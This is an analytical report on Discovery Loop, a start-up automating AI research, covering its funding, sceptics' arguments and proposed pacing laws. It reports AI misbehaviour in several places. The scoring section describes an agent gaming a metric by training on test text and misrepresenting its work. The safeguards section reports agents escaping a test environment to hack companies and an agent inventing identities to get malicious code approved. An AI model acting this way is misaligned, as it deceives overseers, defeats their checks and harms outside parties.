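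The first reading explains Google's decision better. The founders were leaving with or without its money, and could have bought compute from another cloud company. Discovery Loop will also need only a tiny fraction of the compute that Anthropic uses, at least for now. The minority stake gives Google a share of the profits if the company succeeds, and perhaps some useful software, but Google still has to replace two co-leads of Gemini.

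### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Alphabet's shares fell on the news. Reports of the size of the fall differ mainly because they cover different times of day. *Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits*, published shortly after noon, reports a fall of as much as 5.4%, and Nolan wrote that afternoon of a fall of around 5%. The shares then recovered a little and closed at $360.13, down $15.22, or 4.05%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*.

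Alphabet has roughly 12 billion shares, so the fall took about $180 billion off its value. That is eighteen times the highest price reported for Discovery Loop that month. Shareholders can't have been reacting only to the loss of the start-up's future profits, and were probably more worried about Gemini.

Investors had other reasons to worry. Cai, in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, links the fall to the whole leadership overhaul and mentions the delayed Gemini model and the loss of Shazeer and Jumper. Raghunath adds that Alphabet had just reported its first quarter of negative cash flow because of its spending on AI. Investors already knew about the delay and the cash flow, so neither can explain a sudden drop on August 5 by itself, but they could have made investors readier to sell when more bad news came.

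Several big technology companies also slumped that day, and the Nasdaq fell 0.8% while the broader S&P 500 fell 0.2%, according to Newsday (2026). SpaceX, in which Alphabet holds nearly 5%, sank after it increased its spending on AI, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 8/5/2026* (2026). If Alphabet's shares had fallen only as much as the Nasdaq, they would have lost less than a fifth of what they did. The leadership news presumably caused most of the rest, but Hassabis's change of role came out within minutes of the departures, so the share price doesn't show how much of the fall was due to each.

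Analysts disagreed about how much the departures mattered. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Cai that losing the four founders "will leave a mark for some time", despite the depth of talent at Google. According to Kavout's *Alphabet's 4% Drop Masks AI Momentum Amidst Strategic Leadership Shift*, Barton Crockett of Rosenblatt called the sell-off "a bit of a nervous reaction" and noted that frontier models are only part of Alphabet's business. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* for the Monday of that week records a 4.44% gain in the shares, so even after Wednesday's fall they were about 1% higher than at the end of the previous week.

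### Ten billion or fifty billion

In the launch announcement, Dean said the founders would close the seed round "over the next few weeks". By August 13, Business Insider had reported that the company was in talks to raise about $1 billion at a valuation of around $10 billion. In September, Business Insider reported a target of as much as $50 billion, and other outlets were still repeating that figure in October. The round closed on December 2, seventeen weeks after the launch. Dean said it raised $1.2 billion and was oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more than the company took, but he didn't disclose a valuation.

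The news reports that followed didn't mention the $50 billion valuation. Reuters' *AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026) gives no valuation. Stanciuc notes that the company didn't disclose one and recalls the $10 billion figure from August.

The difference matters because the valuation determines how much of the company the investors own. If it is post-money, so that it includes the cash they have just put in, their share is

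$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{new money}}{\text{post-money valuation}}$$

$1.2 billion would buy 12% of the company at a $10 billion valuation, or 2.4% at $50 billion. If those valuations are pre-money, meaning they exclude the new cash, the stakes would be slightly smaller, at 10.7% and 2.3%. Either way, the founders and employees would keep the great majority of the company.

Even these percentages assume that the seed investors bought ordinary shares at a fixed price. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, treated that as uncertain when it assessed the August reports. Young companies often raise money through agreements that convert into shares later, at a price that depends on the next round. These agreements usually cap the valuation used for the conversion, and the $10 billion may have been such a cap.

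The reports don't make clear whether the $50 billion valuation was for the seed round or a later one. Negi (2026), in *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Targets $50 Bn Valuation in New Funding Round*, writes that Dean was seeking "fresh funding" and describes the round led by Radical and Khosla as the company's first, which suggests that the $50 billion was for a later round. But Negi also contrasts the new target with an earlier plan that "would have" valued the company at about $10 billion, which could mean that the higher valuation replaced the lower one. This is possible because the seed round was still open at the time. It would also help explain why the round took seventeen weeks to close instead of the expected few, although collecting money from more than 200 individuals could explain that too.

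The seed investors most likely invested at a valuation near $10 billion, and the founders or their backers were then sounding out buyers for another round at a much higher price. If Radical and Khosla each put in a quarter of the seed money, each would own 3% of the company at a $10 billion valuation, but only 0.6% at $50 billion. They had publicly agreed to lead the round on August 5, presumably with a price in mind, and would have had little reason to accept a fifth as many shares for the same money six weeks later. The amount the company finally raised is also close to the $1 billion in the August report.

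This is an inference, and some investors could have joined the seed round late and paid more than the leaders did. The company had not announced plans for a second round by December 2. A target valuation is only what a seller hopes to get. Early investors gain from reports of a high target, because a later sale at a $50 billion valuation would make shares bought at a $10 billion valuation worth up to five times as much on paper.

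### Similar companies

Other investors had recently invested comparable sums in young AI companies. LeCun's AMI Labs, the closest match in round size, raised a $1.03 billion seed round in March 2026, four months after it was founded. Discovery Loop was also about four months old when it closed its own round.

Recursive Superintelligence is closer in purpose. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* explains the idea by noting that AI is code and can now write code. The company is building systems that experiment on themselves, find their own weaknesses, write their own tests and rewrite their own software. It plans to start with the science of AI, then turn to drugs, batteries and fusion. Its well-known founders are led by Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce. The Decoder described the company as four months old when reporting on its fundraising.

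Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded, is much larger. It aims to build an "artificial general engineer" that automates parts of designing and manufacturing products like jet engines, according to AI Brief's *Bezos-backed Prometheus raises $12B for an 'artificial general engineer'* (2026). It had already launched with $6.2 billion and had about 150 employees.

The table treats every valuation as post-money. The fourth column shows each valuation minus the new cash, which is the value investors put on everything else the company had, mainly its people and plans.

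| Company | New money | Valuation | Valuation minus new money | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Superintelligence | $0.65 billion | $4.65 billion | $4 billion | 14% |
| Discovery Loop, at the August figure | $1.2 billion | $10 billion | $8.8 billion | 12% |
| Discovery Loop, at the September figure | $1.2 billion | $50 billion | $48.8 billion | 2.4% |
| Prometheus | $12 billion | $41 billion | $29 billion | 29% |

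At $10 billion, Discovery Loop looks expensive but not unreasonable. Investors would have paid about twice as much for its team and plans as for Recursive's, and received a similar share of the company. At $50 billion, they would have paid twelve times as much for the team and plans as for Recursive's. Prometheus had a similar headline valuation, but it had more than three times as many employees as Discovery Loop has now, and over a quarter of its valuation was cash it had just raised.

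### Whether the founders' record justifies the price

Kaul's own rules help show how much a company bought at these prices would have to grow. He told TBPN that a venture firm should expect 60 to 70% of its investments to fail, and that its clients will keep investing if they get back more than three or four times their money. Suppose 70% of investments return nothing. To triple the fund's money, the rest must return ten times their cost on average. A company bought at a $10 billion valuation would then have to reach $100 billion, and one bought at $50 billion, $500 billion. These targets would be higher if the companies later sold new shares, as companies that need a lot of compute usually do.

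Kaul thinks outcomes of this size have become much more common. He cited Instagram and WhatsApp, which Facebook bought for $1 billion and $19 billion, and thinks each would be worth a trillion dollars today. If Discovery Loop had even a 3% chance of becoming worth a trillion dollars, that chance alone would be worth $30 billion before allowing for dilution, delay or risk. An investor who believes this can reasonably pay $10 billion even while expecting to lose the money. But nobody can measure that probability for a company like this, and at 0.5% the same calculation gives $5 billion, which makes a $10 billion price look too high.

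The founders' record is the main reason to choose a higher number. They have repeatedly built things worth far more than they cost. The best recent example may be the TPU, a chip Dean helped start. Google Cloud's revenue rose 82% to $24.8 billion in the quarter before the launch, and Raghunath reports that Pichai named demand for TPUs as one of the main drivers. Someone who has helped start one business of that size is more likely than most people to help start another. The record also makes hiring easier, and a small team that uses compute well could save hundreds of millions of dollars.

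However, the founders built nearly all of this inside Google. Google provided the TPU's funding, chip engineers and enormous internal demand, and it took more than a decade for outsiders to begin buying it in large numbers. The 4,400 people on the pitch-deck slide were also Google employees. The founders' best-known systems are not evidence that they can find customers for a new company or set prices. Kaul joked that Dean could code an agent to run the payroll in the time it takes to get a coffee. He expects Khosla Ventures to help with recruiting, pay structures and introductions, and thinks Dean chose investors who would push back rather than cheer him on.

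Comparable deals are weak support for the price, since similar investors set those prices during the same boom. One of TBPN's hosts worried that start-ups were announcing rounds of half a billion or a billion dollars every day, and compared the total to a debt that venture firms will eventually have to repay. Kaul agreed there was a lot of truth in this. He also warned against counting on a large company to buy a struggling lab for its staff. He said that in the deals for the AI companies Windsurf and Scale AI, individuals captured much of the value and investors got far less than the headline price.

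Discovery Loop is very different from the investments Kaul prefers. Khosla Ventures put about $5 million into Rocket Lab for a third of the company, when few people were paying attention to it, and still owned 28% when Rocket Lab went public. Kaul wants firms to own around 20% of a company and help build it, and he would bet against any fund that put more than half its money into large rounds shared by many investors at very high valuations. At the August price, six firms and more than 200 individuals would together own 12% of Discovery Loop. Kaul defends the investment by saying that only a portion of the fund goes into deals like this, and that Dean is someone "you can't say no to".

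That is a fair defence of a small bet at $10 billion, but a much weaker one at $50 billion. Between the August and September reports, the founders were still interviewing people in a café and had published no results that could make the company worth five times as much. The higher figure is better evidence of how badly investors wanted a stake in Dean's company than of anything the company had done.

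## The sceptics' case: ideas, scoring and compute

The investors are betting that a system that runs far more experiments will make far more discoveries. Sceptics doubt this because good ideas may be scarcer than experiments, many important results are hard to score, and there may not be enough compute. Most accept that AI has some use in research, and mainly question how much a faster loop would help and in which fields.

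### Whether the ideas run out

Some of this doubt comes from the founders. Vinyals reportedly told Wired that current models are not very strong at coming up with new ideas to try, and Dean isn't sure they would choose problems well. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) describe a common view that agents can now contribute to frontier research on their own, but pick only the low-hanging fruit. They attribute this view to the AI researchers Andrej Karpathy, Nathan Lambert and Ryan Greenblatt and the mathematician Terence Tao. Models have improved a great deal since the paper came out in April 2026, but the worry doesn't depend on one generation of models.

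A simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose each idea for cutting the cost of training a model is an independent random draw. The average idea changes nothing, and the savings follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the best of 10 ideas then saves about 1.5%, the best of 100 saves 2.5%, the best of 1,000 saves 3.2% and the best of 10,000 saves 3.9%. So a thousandfold increase in experiments, from 10 to 10,000, multiplies the best result by only about 2.5. The expected best of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution can never exceed a limit that grows very slowly:

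$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] \le \sqrt{2 \ln n}$$

Ideas from copies of the same model would do worse, because they aren't independent. If every pair of ideas has a correlation of 0.5, the best of 10,000 saves about 2.7%, roughly as much as the best of 200 independent ideas.

However, the bell curve may be the wrong shape, because it makes very large gains almost impossible and machine learning has had some, such as the nearly tenfold saving that Dean reported for early mixture-of-experts models. A Pareto distribution has a much fatter tail, and with an exponent of 2, the same thousandfold increase could multiply the best result by about 30.

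A team can also use more than the single best idea. Out of 10,000 draws from the bell curve, about 230 would each save more than 2%, whereas ten draws have only a one-in-five chance of including one that good. Combining those 230 would save far more than the best one alone, although improvements to the same model often overlap.

The best reply is that the loop learns from its results, so its later ideas come from a better distribution. Suppose the system runs 1,000 experiments in ten rounds of 100, starting each round from the best result of the previous one. If every round offers the same spread of gains, the savings add up to about 25 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for 1,000 experiments run all at once. Even if the spread halved every round, the total would be about 5. However, ten rounds take ten times as long as one.

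How much a system can learn this way depends on whether one result helps to predict the next. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, discusses this in a draft essay, *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (2025). He argues that if every possible design is an independent draw, AI won't help at all, because only a test can show which designs are good. If the designs have some hidden structure, AI could help a great deal. Learning-rate schedules clearly have structure, since a small change to the schedule usually changes the error only slightly. Earlier results are much less help in predicting how well a completely new kind of network will work.

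Even when there is structure to learn from, only so many agents can do useful work at once. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, thinks the standard economic models of automated research leave out this limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hired, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. A million AI researchers would similarly have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and fit the pieces together. Copies of one model also tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

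In Trammell's model, research keeps accelerating only if the tools for dividing and combining work improve fast enough. He expects automated researchers to get a large one-time boost here, because copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. This objection probably worries Discovery Loop less than it would most companies, given Dean and Ghemawat's work on systems like MapReduce. But with an unsolved research problem, unlike most calculations, nobody knows in advance how to divide the work.

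Models may also be getting better at choosing between ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says that in some situations AI systems predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. Judging ideas is different from having them, but a system that can rank its own ideas could generate thousands with little compute and use the rest on the best few.

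### Results that are hard to score

The founders claim only that their method works for measurable outcomes, which may leave out a large part of research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) point out that most tests of AI's ability to do AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. AI has improved rapidly on those tasks, but the three see a "growing chasm" between easily verified tasks and open-ended work. They have begun testing agents on open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. Results like this can go out of date within months, and the three plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

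A score can also mislead when one exists. Suppose a system tries 1,000 learning-rate schedules and keeps the one with the lowest error. The schedules' true effects on the error have a standard deviation of 0.01, and luck in each run adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The winner will seem to lower the error by about 0.072, but on average only a fifth of that is real:

$$\text{true gain} = 0.072 \times \frac{0.01^2}{0.01^2 + 0.02^2} \approx 0.014$$

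This is selection on noise. The winning schedule is probably better than average, but it was mostly lucky. A larger search widens the gap between the measured gain and the true gain, because there are more chances for extreme luck. A simple remedy is to run the fifty best schedules ten more times each, which would remove most of the gap and add only 50% to the compute used by the original search.

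Suppose an agent copies the test text into the training data. The model has now been trained on the answers, so its error drops by 0.3 and it beats every honest attempt. Rerunning the experiment doesn't expose the trick, because it works every time. This is gaming the metric, which means raising the score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Chan and colleagues note that today's AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. A loop with thousands of agents creates thousands of opportunities to cheat, and then selects the attempts with the highest scores.

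Researchers can defend against this trick by keeping the test text where agents can't reach it and checking the winner on a second test. Defending is harder when the score only roughly measures the real goal. For example, a molecule can score well in a simulator but fail in reality, even if nobody has tampered with the simulator.

FutureSearch, the forecasting company, has applied a similar argument to Discovery Loop itself. FutureSearch's *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Should Automate Chip Design First* estimates the chance of an independently recognised breakthrough by the end of 2028 in each of six fields, assuming that the company makes that field its main focus outside machine learning:

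| Field | Chance of a breakthrough |
|---|---|
| Chip design | 28% |
| Tools for scientific discovery | 25% |
| Cybersecurity | 23% |
| Health informatics | 22% |
| Fusion energy | 18% |
| Better medicines | 12% |

The forecaster, who used to work at Google, argues that Google DeepMind's quickest scientific successes came in fields with plenty of data and a clear score. Projects that depended on laboratories or hospitals went more slowly or failed. Medicines come last even though the percentages are probably a little generous, as FutureSearch admits, because Discovery Loop would tend to choose a field where its early experiments had gone well.

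The first of two good replies to the scoring objection is that people can build better scores. Slow clinical trials don't settle the argument about AI and medicine for Kapoor and colleagues, who ask what stops researchers from doing more drug testing by computer simulation and how regulators might change their procedures. An accurate simulation would replace part of a slow hospital process with a test that an automated loop could use.

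The other reply is that success on narrow tasks may lead to progress elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will speed up work with clear scores, such as optimising algorithms, well before it speeds up messier work. But a system that is very good at optimising algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data is scarce and feedback is slow. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, so this reply is more speculative than the first.

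The objection is therefore minor for the first stage of Discovery Loop's plan, because most machine learning experiments already produce a numerical result. It is much more serious for the Grand Challenges, where someone would first have to devise the scores.

### The compute bill

Experiments also cost money. Take the two-day training run from the earlier learning-rate example, and give each of 1,000 loops eight chips. Each loop then uses 8 × 48 = 384 chip-hours. At the earlier assumed price of $3 an hour for a chip, one round costs

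$$1{,}000 \times 384 \times \$3 \approx \$1.15 \text{ million}$$

At this rate the whole $1.2 billion seed round would pay for about 1,000 rounds and nothing else.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because an automated cycle takes a little over two days in that example. At that rate, 1,000 rounds would take about six years and cost just under $200 million a year. A company with this much money can easily afford to run thousands of small experiments at once.

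Larger experiments are the main problem. With 80 chips for each loop, the money would run out in about seven months. With 800, it would last about three weeks, and running a thousand experiments in parallel would require 800,000 chips. Google may charge less than $3, but no plausible discount would make experiments on that scale affordable.

Much therefore depends on whether small experiments are enough. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models, and the gap between the two widens as those models grow. But researchers can already use results from very small models to predict the performance of much larger ones, and more research could improve these predictions.

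### Whether researchers can replace compute

Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a shortage of compute. More researchers might design experiments more carefully or choose better ones, but they might also just spend their time waiting for chips.

The usual measure of how easily researchers and compute can replace each other is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, so a lab with plenty of researchers can get by with less compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers helps less and less unless compute grows too. At σ = 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

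Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and they measured how strongly the labs responded by using more compute per employee:

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

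Here *K* is the compute used for research, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is the average wage and *r* is the price of compute. This gave σ = 2.58, which means researchers can replace compute quite easily.

They then assumed instead that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the best current models. Such experiments become more expensive as the models grow, even while each unit of compute gets cheaper. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that researchers can hardly substitute for these experiments. The table shows how both estimates changed in their checks.

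| Data used | σ for total research compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu say the results were qualitatively similar in every check. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell below 1, which would mean researchers and compute are mild complements rather than strong substitutes.

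The second estimate has a bigger weakness, because they had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the estimate "badly wrong". According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, so experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, not a third as much. A different ratio wouldn't affect σ if it stayed constant, but it is hard to be confident that it did.

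Extrapolating from small experiments also helps less in this model than one might expect. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many, but this is a one-time gain that leaves σ unchanged. The agents would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to escape the bottleneck permanently.

Later work hasn't settled the question. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still left limits on experimental compute to future research. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the pair's 2025 findings inconclusive and proposes better tests. A lab could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and see which teams make the most progress. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with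 twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Discovery Loop would be an unusually good place to run the randomised test, because it could change the number of agents on a problem far more easily than other labs can reassign people.

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of how strong the whole feedback loop is. In their model, AI progress keeps accelerating without any extra people or chips if

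$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of capability on research} \times \text{effect of efficiency on capability} > 1$$

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. They put the first term at about 1 and the last at about 6.5, so each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points. That works out at about 9% a point, and the true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The feedback therefore doesn't seem strong enough yet, although it appears to be getting stronger.

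This conclusion is quite sensitive to the first term, the return to research. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI. At 1.9, the threshold falls from 15% to about 8%, so a gain of 9% a point would be enough to keep the process accelerating. The data are therefore too uncertain to establish whether the process would fade or keep accelerating.

### One slow step

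Evidence on how people and AI work together is much better for ordinary software work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) linked records of AI use to the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared matched developers before and after they adopted AI tools. Autocomplete raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative effect rose to 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

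The extra coding had a much smaller effect on what reached users. MIT Sloan reports that it led to 50% more projects but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

They explain this by weak links: people still have to do some of the steps between writing code and releasing it, and those steps hold back the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of just 0.25. If the two kinds of effort have equal weight, output *Y* depends on AI effort *A* and human effort *H* like this:

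$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Assuming equal weights and starting from *A* = *H* = 1, raising AI effort by 180% increases output by about 24%. Unlimited AI effort would increase it by only 26%.

The founders would presumably answer that they want to automate every step, so that people no longer slow the process down. This is plausible for machine learning, but releasing an app involves much more human judgement, since someone has to decide whether it is good enough and whether anyone wants it.

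The lack of extra app use is also weaker evidence against Discovery Loop than it first appears. People have limited time for apps, so releasing many new ones can't increase total use by much. But a cheaper way to train models is worth having even if only one company uses it, and Discovery Loop plans to use the method itself. The weak-link problem becomes more serious when the company moves on to drugs or materials, which need slow laboratory tests.

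## The case for outside limits, and what public-benefit status requires

The sceptics doubt that Discovery Loop's method will produce many important discoveries, but other people worry that it might. They fear that recursive self-improvement could improve AI faster than anyone can test it, build safeguards or pass laws. Many of them work at AI companies, including Google, where the founders worked until August.

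### How research could outrun safeguards

The argument goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). A machine that surpassed people at every such activity could therefore design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Discovery Loop's plan doesn't need a machine that capable, because an AI that is good at machine learning research and ordinary at everything else could still help build a better one.

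Some evidence suggests that this has started. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that AI now leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they used to in two years, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with development, though it called that figure very uncertain. Salvaggio adds that Anthropic commissioned METR's work and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check it properly.

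The next step in the argument is that testing takes time. Suppose evaluators need six weeks to examine a model thoroughly. If a new model appears every six months, they finish more than four months before the next one, but if one appears every two weeks, three newer models exist by the time they report on the first. Evaluators can automate some tests, but learning how people misuse a model in practice still takes months.

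Institutions are even slower to adapt. Two days before Discovery Loop's launch, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a chief technology officer at Google, wrote that political, economic and legal institutions "weren't built to absorb AI" this quickly, as quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

Faults could also pass from one model to the next. A model with a hidden flaw might write both the training code for its successor and the tests meant to find flaws. People would then rely on the system to check itself as its work became harder for them to follow.

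On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute described an Anthropic agent that had invented identities and tried to get a real developer to approve malicious code during an unusually permissive test. The incident caused no known harm. Neither case involved an AI improving itself, but developers who can't reliably contain their current agents have reason to be careful about letting those agents build new ones.

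AI can speed up safety research as well as capabilities research, and safeguards might keep up if automation doubled the pace of both. But automation could speed up capabilities more, at least at first, because an automated loop works best when a computer can score the result. It is easy to measure whether a model's error has fallen, and much harder to measure whether the model will behave well in a situation its testers haven't thought of. A shortage of compute might slow down the whole process, but it wouldn't remove this difference.

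Even a company that accepts all this has a reason not to slow down alone. Suppose two labs are equally advanced, and each could gain two months on the other by skipping a two-month safety check. Each does better by skipping it, whatever the other does, although both might prefer that neither skipped it. This is why Axios compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, and why many people inside them want a rule that applies to everyone.

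### The open letter of July 28

On July 28, 2026, eight days before Discovery Loop's launch, employees of companies that build frontier models published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the number later passed 1,300.

The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One such tool might let countries check how much compute their rivals use for AI research. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools would be for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. The signatories didn't ask for a slowdown now or propose a date or threshold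 for one.

OpenAI backed the letter in similarly conditional terms. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

The request would place no duty on Discovery Loop or any other company. It also contains no size limit, so the tools could in principle apply to a company with 43 employees. The meaning of "frontier" is unclear. If it refers to the most capable models, Discovery Loop may be well behind it. If it refers to the automation of AI development, a small company that has agents do all of that work could be ahead of much larger ones. Some signatories worked at venture-backed labs such as Thinking Machines, so support for pacing wasn't limited to the largest companies.

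The education company SmarterX names five of the best-known signatories, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. None of the five is a founder of Discovery Loop, but its four founders still worked at Google that day and could be among the hundreds of less prominent signatories.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could catch up. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, having democratic governments and industry set the pace together, and seeking an agreement with China.

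Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out on November 30. It outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a broader system for pacing the frontier. The speed limit, a waiting period between finishing a new frontier model and using it to improve the next one, matters most for Discovery Loop. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by the technology writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

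A fixed wait has a useful property. Suppose each new model takes *b* days to build, the wait lasts *w* days, and work on the next model can't start until the wait is over. Then

$$\text{generations per year} = \frac{365}{b + w}$$

| Time to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
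| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 60-day wait would limit developers to about six generations a year, however quickly AI learned to build them. The rule would slow a very fast developer a great deal but have fairly little effect on a slow one, which is what people who fear an explosion want. The real effect would be smaller than in the table, because older models could keep working on the next one during the wait.

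Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days fits the prisoner's dilemma well, because a company will accept a short delay alone but wants its competitors to share a long one. A less generous reader might say that Anthropic has chosen a wait too short to do it much harm.

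Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether. He thinks a pause is infeasible, would deprive the world of great benefits and could let authoritarian states get ahead. He also believes companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

Whether the plan would reach Discovery Loop depends on what counts as a frontier company or model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law to which Amodei links, offers one possible test. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heavier duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Discovery Loop is very unlikely to have that much revenue soon, but it could afford the training run. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, the run takes

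$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3{,}600} \approx 69 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, that comes to about $210 million, roughly a sixth of the seed round. So a test based on compute could cover the company, though one based on revenue or staff probably wouldn't.

One further gap is that a company running agents on another lab's model might never train one large enough to count. Discovery Loop's launch website refers to "utilizing frontier AI models" without identifying whose models they are. A second gap is that a wait that starts with each new model may miss a system that improves through thousands of small changes to its training methods, software and instructions, which could together amount to a much stronger model though none would look like one alone.

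It would be reasonable to exempt a company that runs small experiments on modest hardware, since embedded evaluators would be a heavy burden for 43 people. A blanket exemption for small companies is harder to defend, because a large lab could invest in a small one, let it run the loop without waiting, and then adopt the results. There is no evidence that Google invested in Discovery Loop for this reason, but results might move easily between the two through their planned joint work on a research framework.

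### The bans proposed in Congress

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar's office (2026) announced on September 23. In a statement published by Sanders's office, Casar argued that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

The bill would clearly apply to small companies. Sanders and Casar write in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that no "person or entity" could develop or deploy a superintelligent system. Their definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, any that could easily be modified to do so, and any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

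A tool that only tunes learning-rate schedules wouldn't meet this definition, but a general research agent that can write code, design molecules and plan its own experiments might. The founders hope to build something much closer to the general agent. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place. Depending on what counts as advanced, this could stop Discovery Loop's work long before anyone called its system superintelligent.

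In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). The definition would matter even more here than in Amodei's plan. If the ban covered any AI that helps to build better AI, Discovery Loop would be an obvious target, since its founders want to start with that kind of AI. Nearly every other AI company would be a target too, because their engineers all use coding agents.

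Ginns and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the term applies only when the AI thinks of a change to itself or its successor, makes it, tests it and builds it in, with no human involvement at any stage. The first three stages are close to Discovery Loop's description of its loop. But the company could stay outside a ban worded this way by having a person approve each change, even if that person approved two hundred a day and provided little oversight. Lawmakers would therefore need to decide how much attention counts as involvement.

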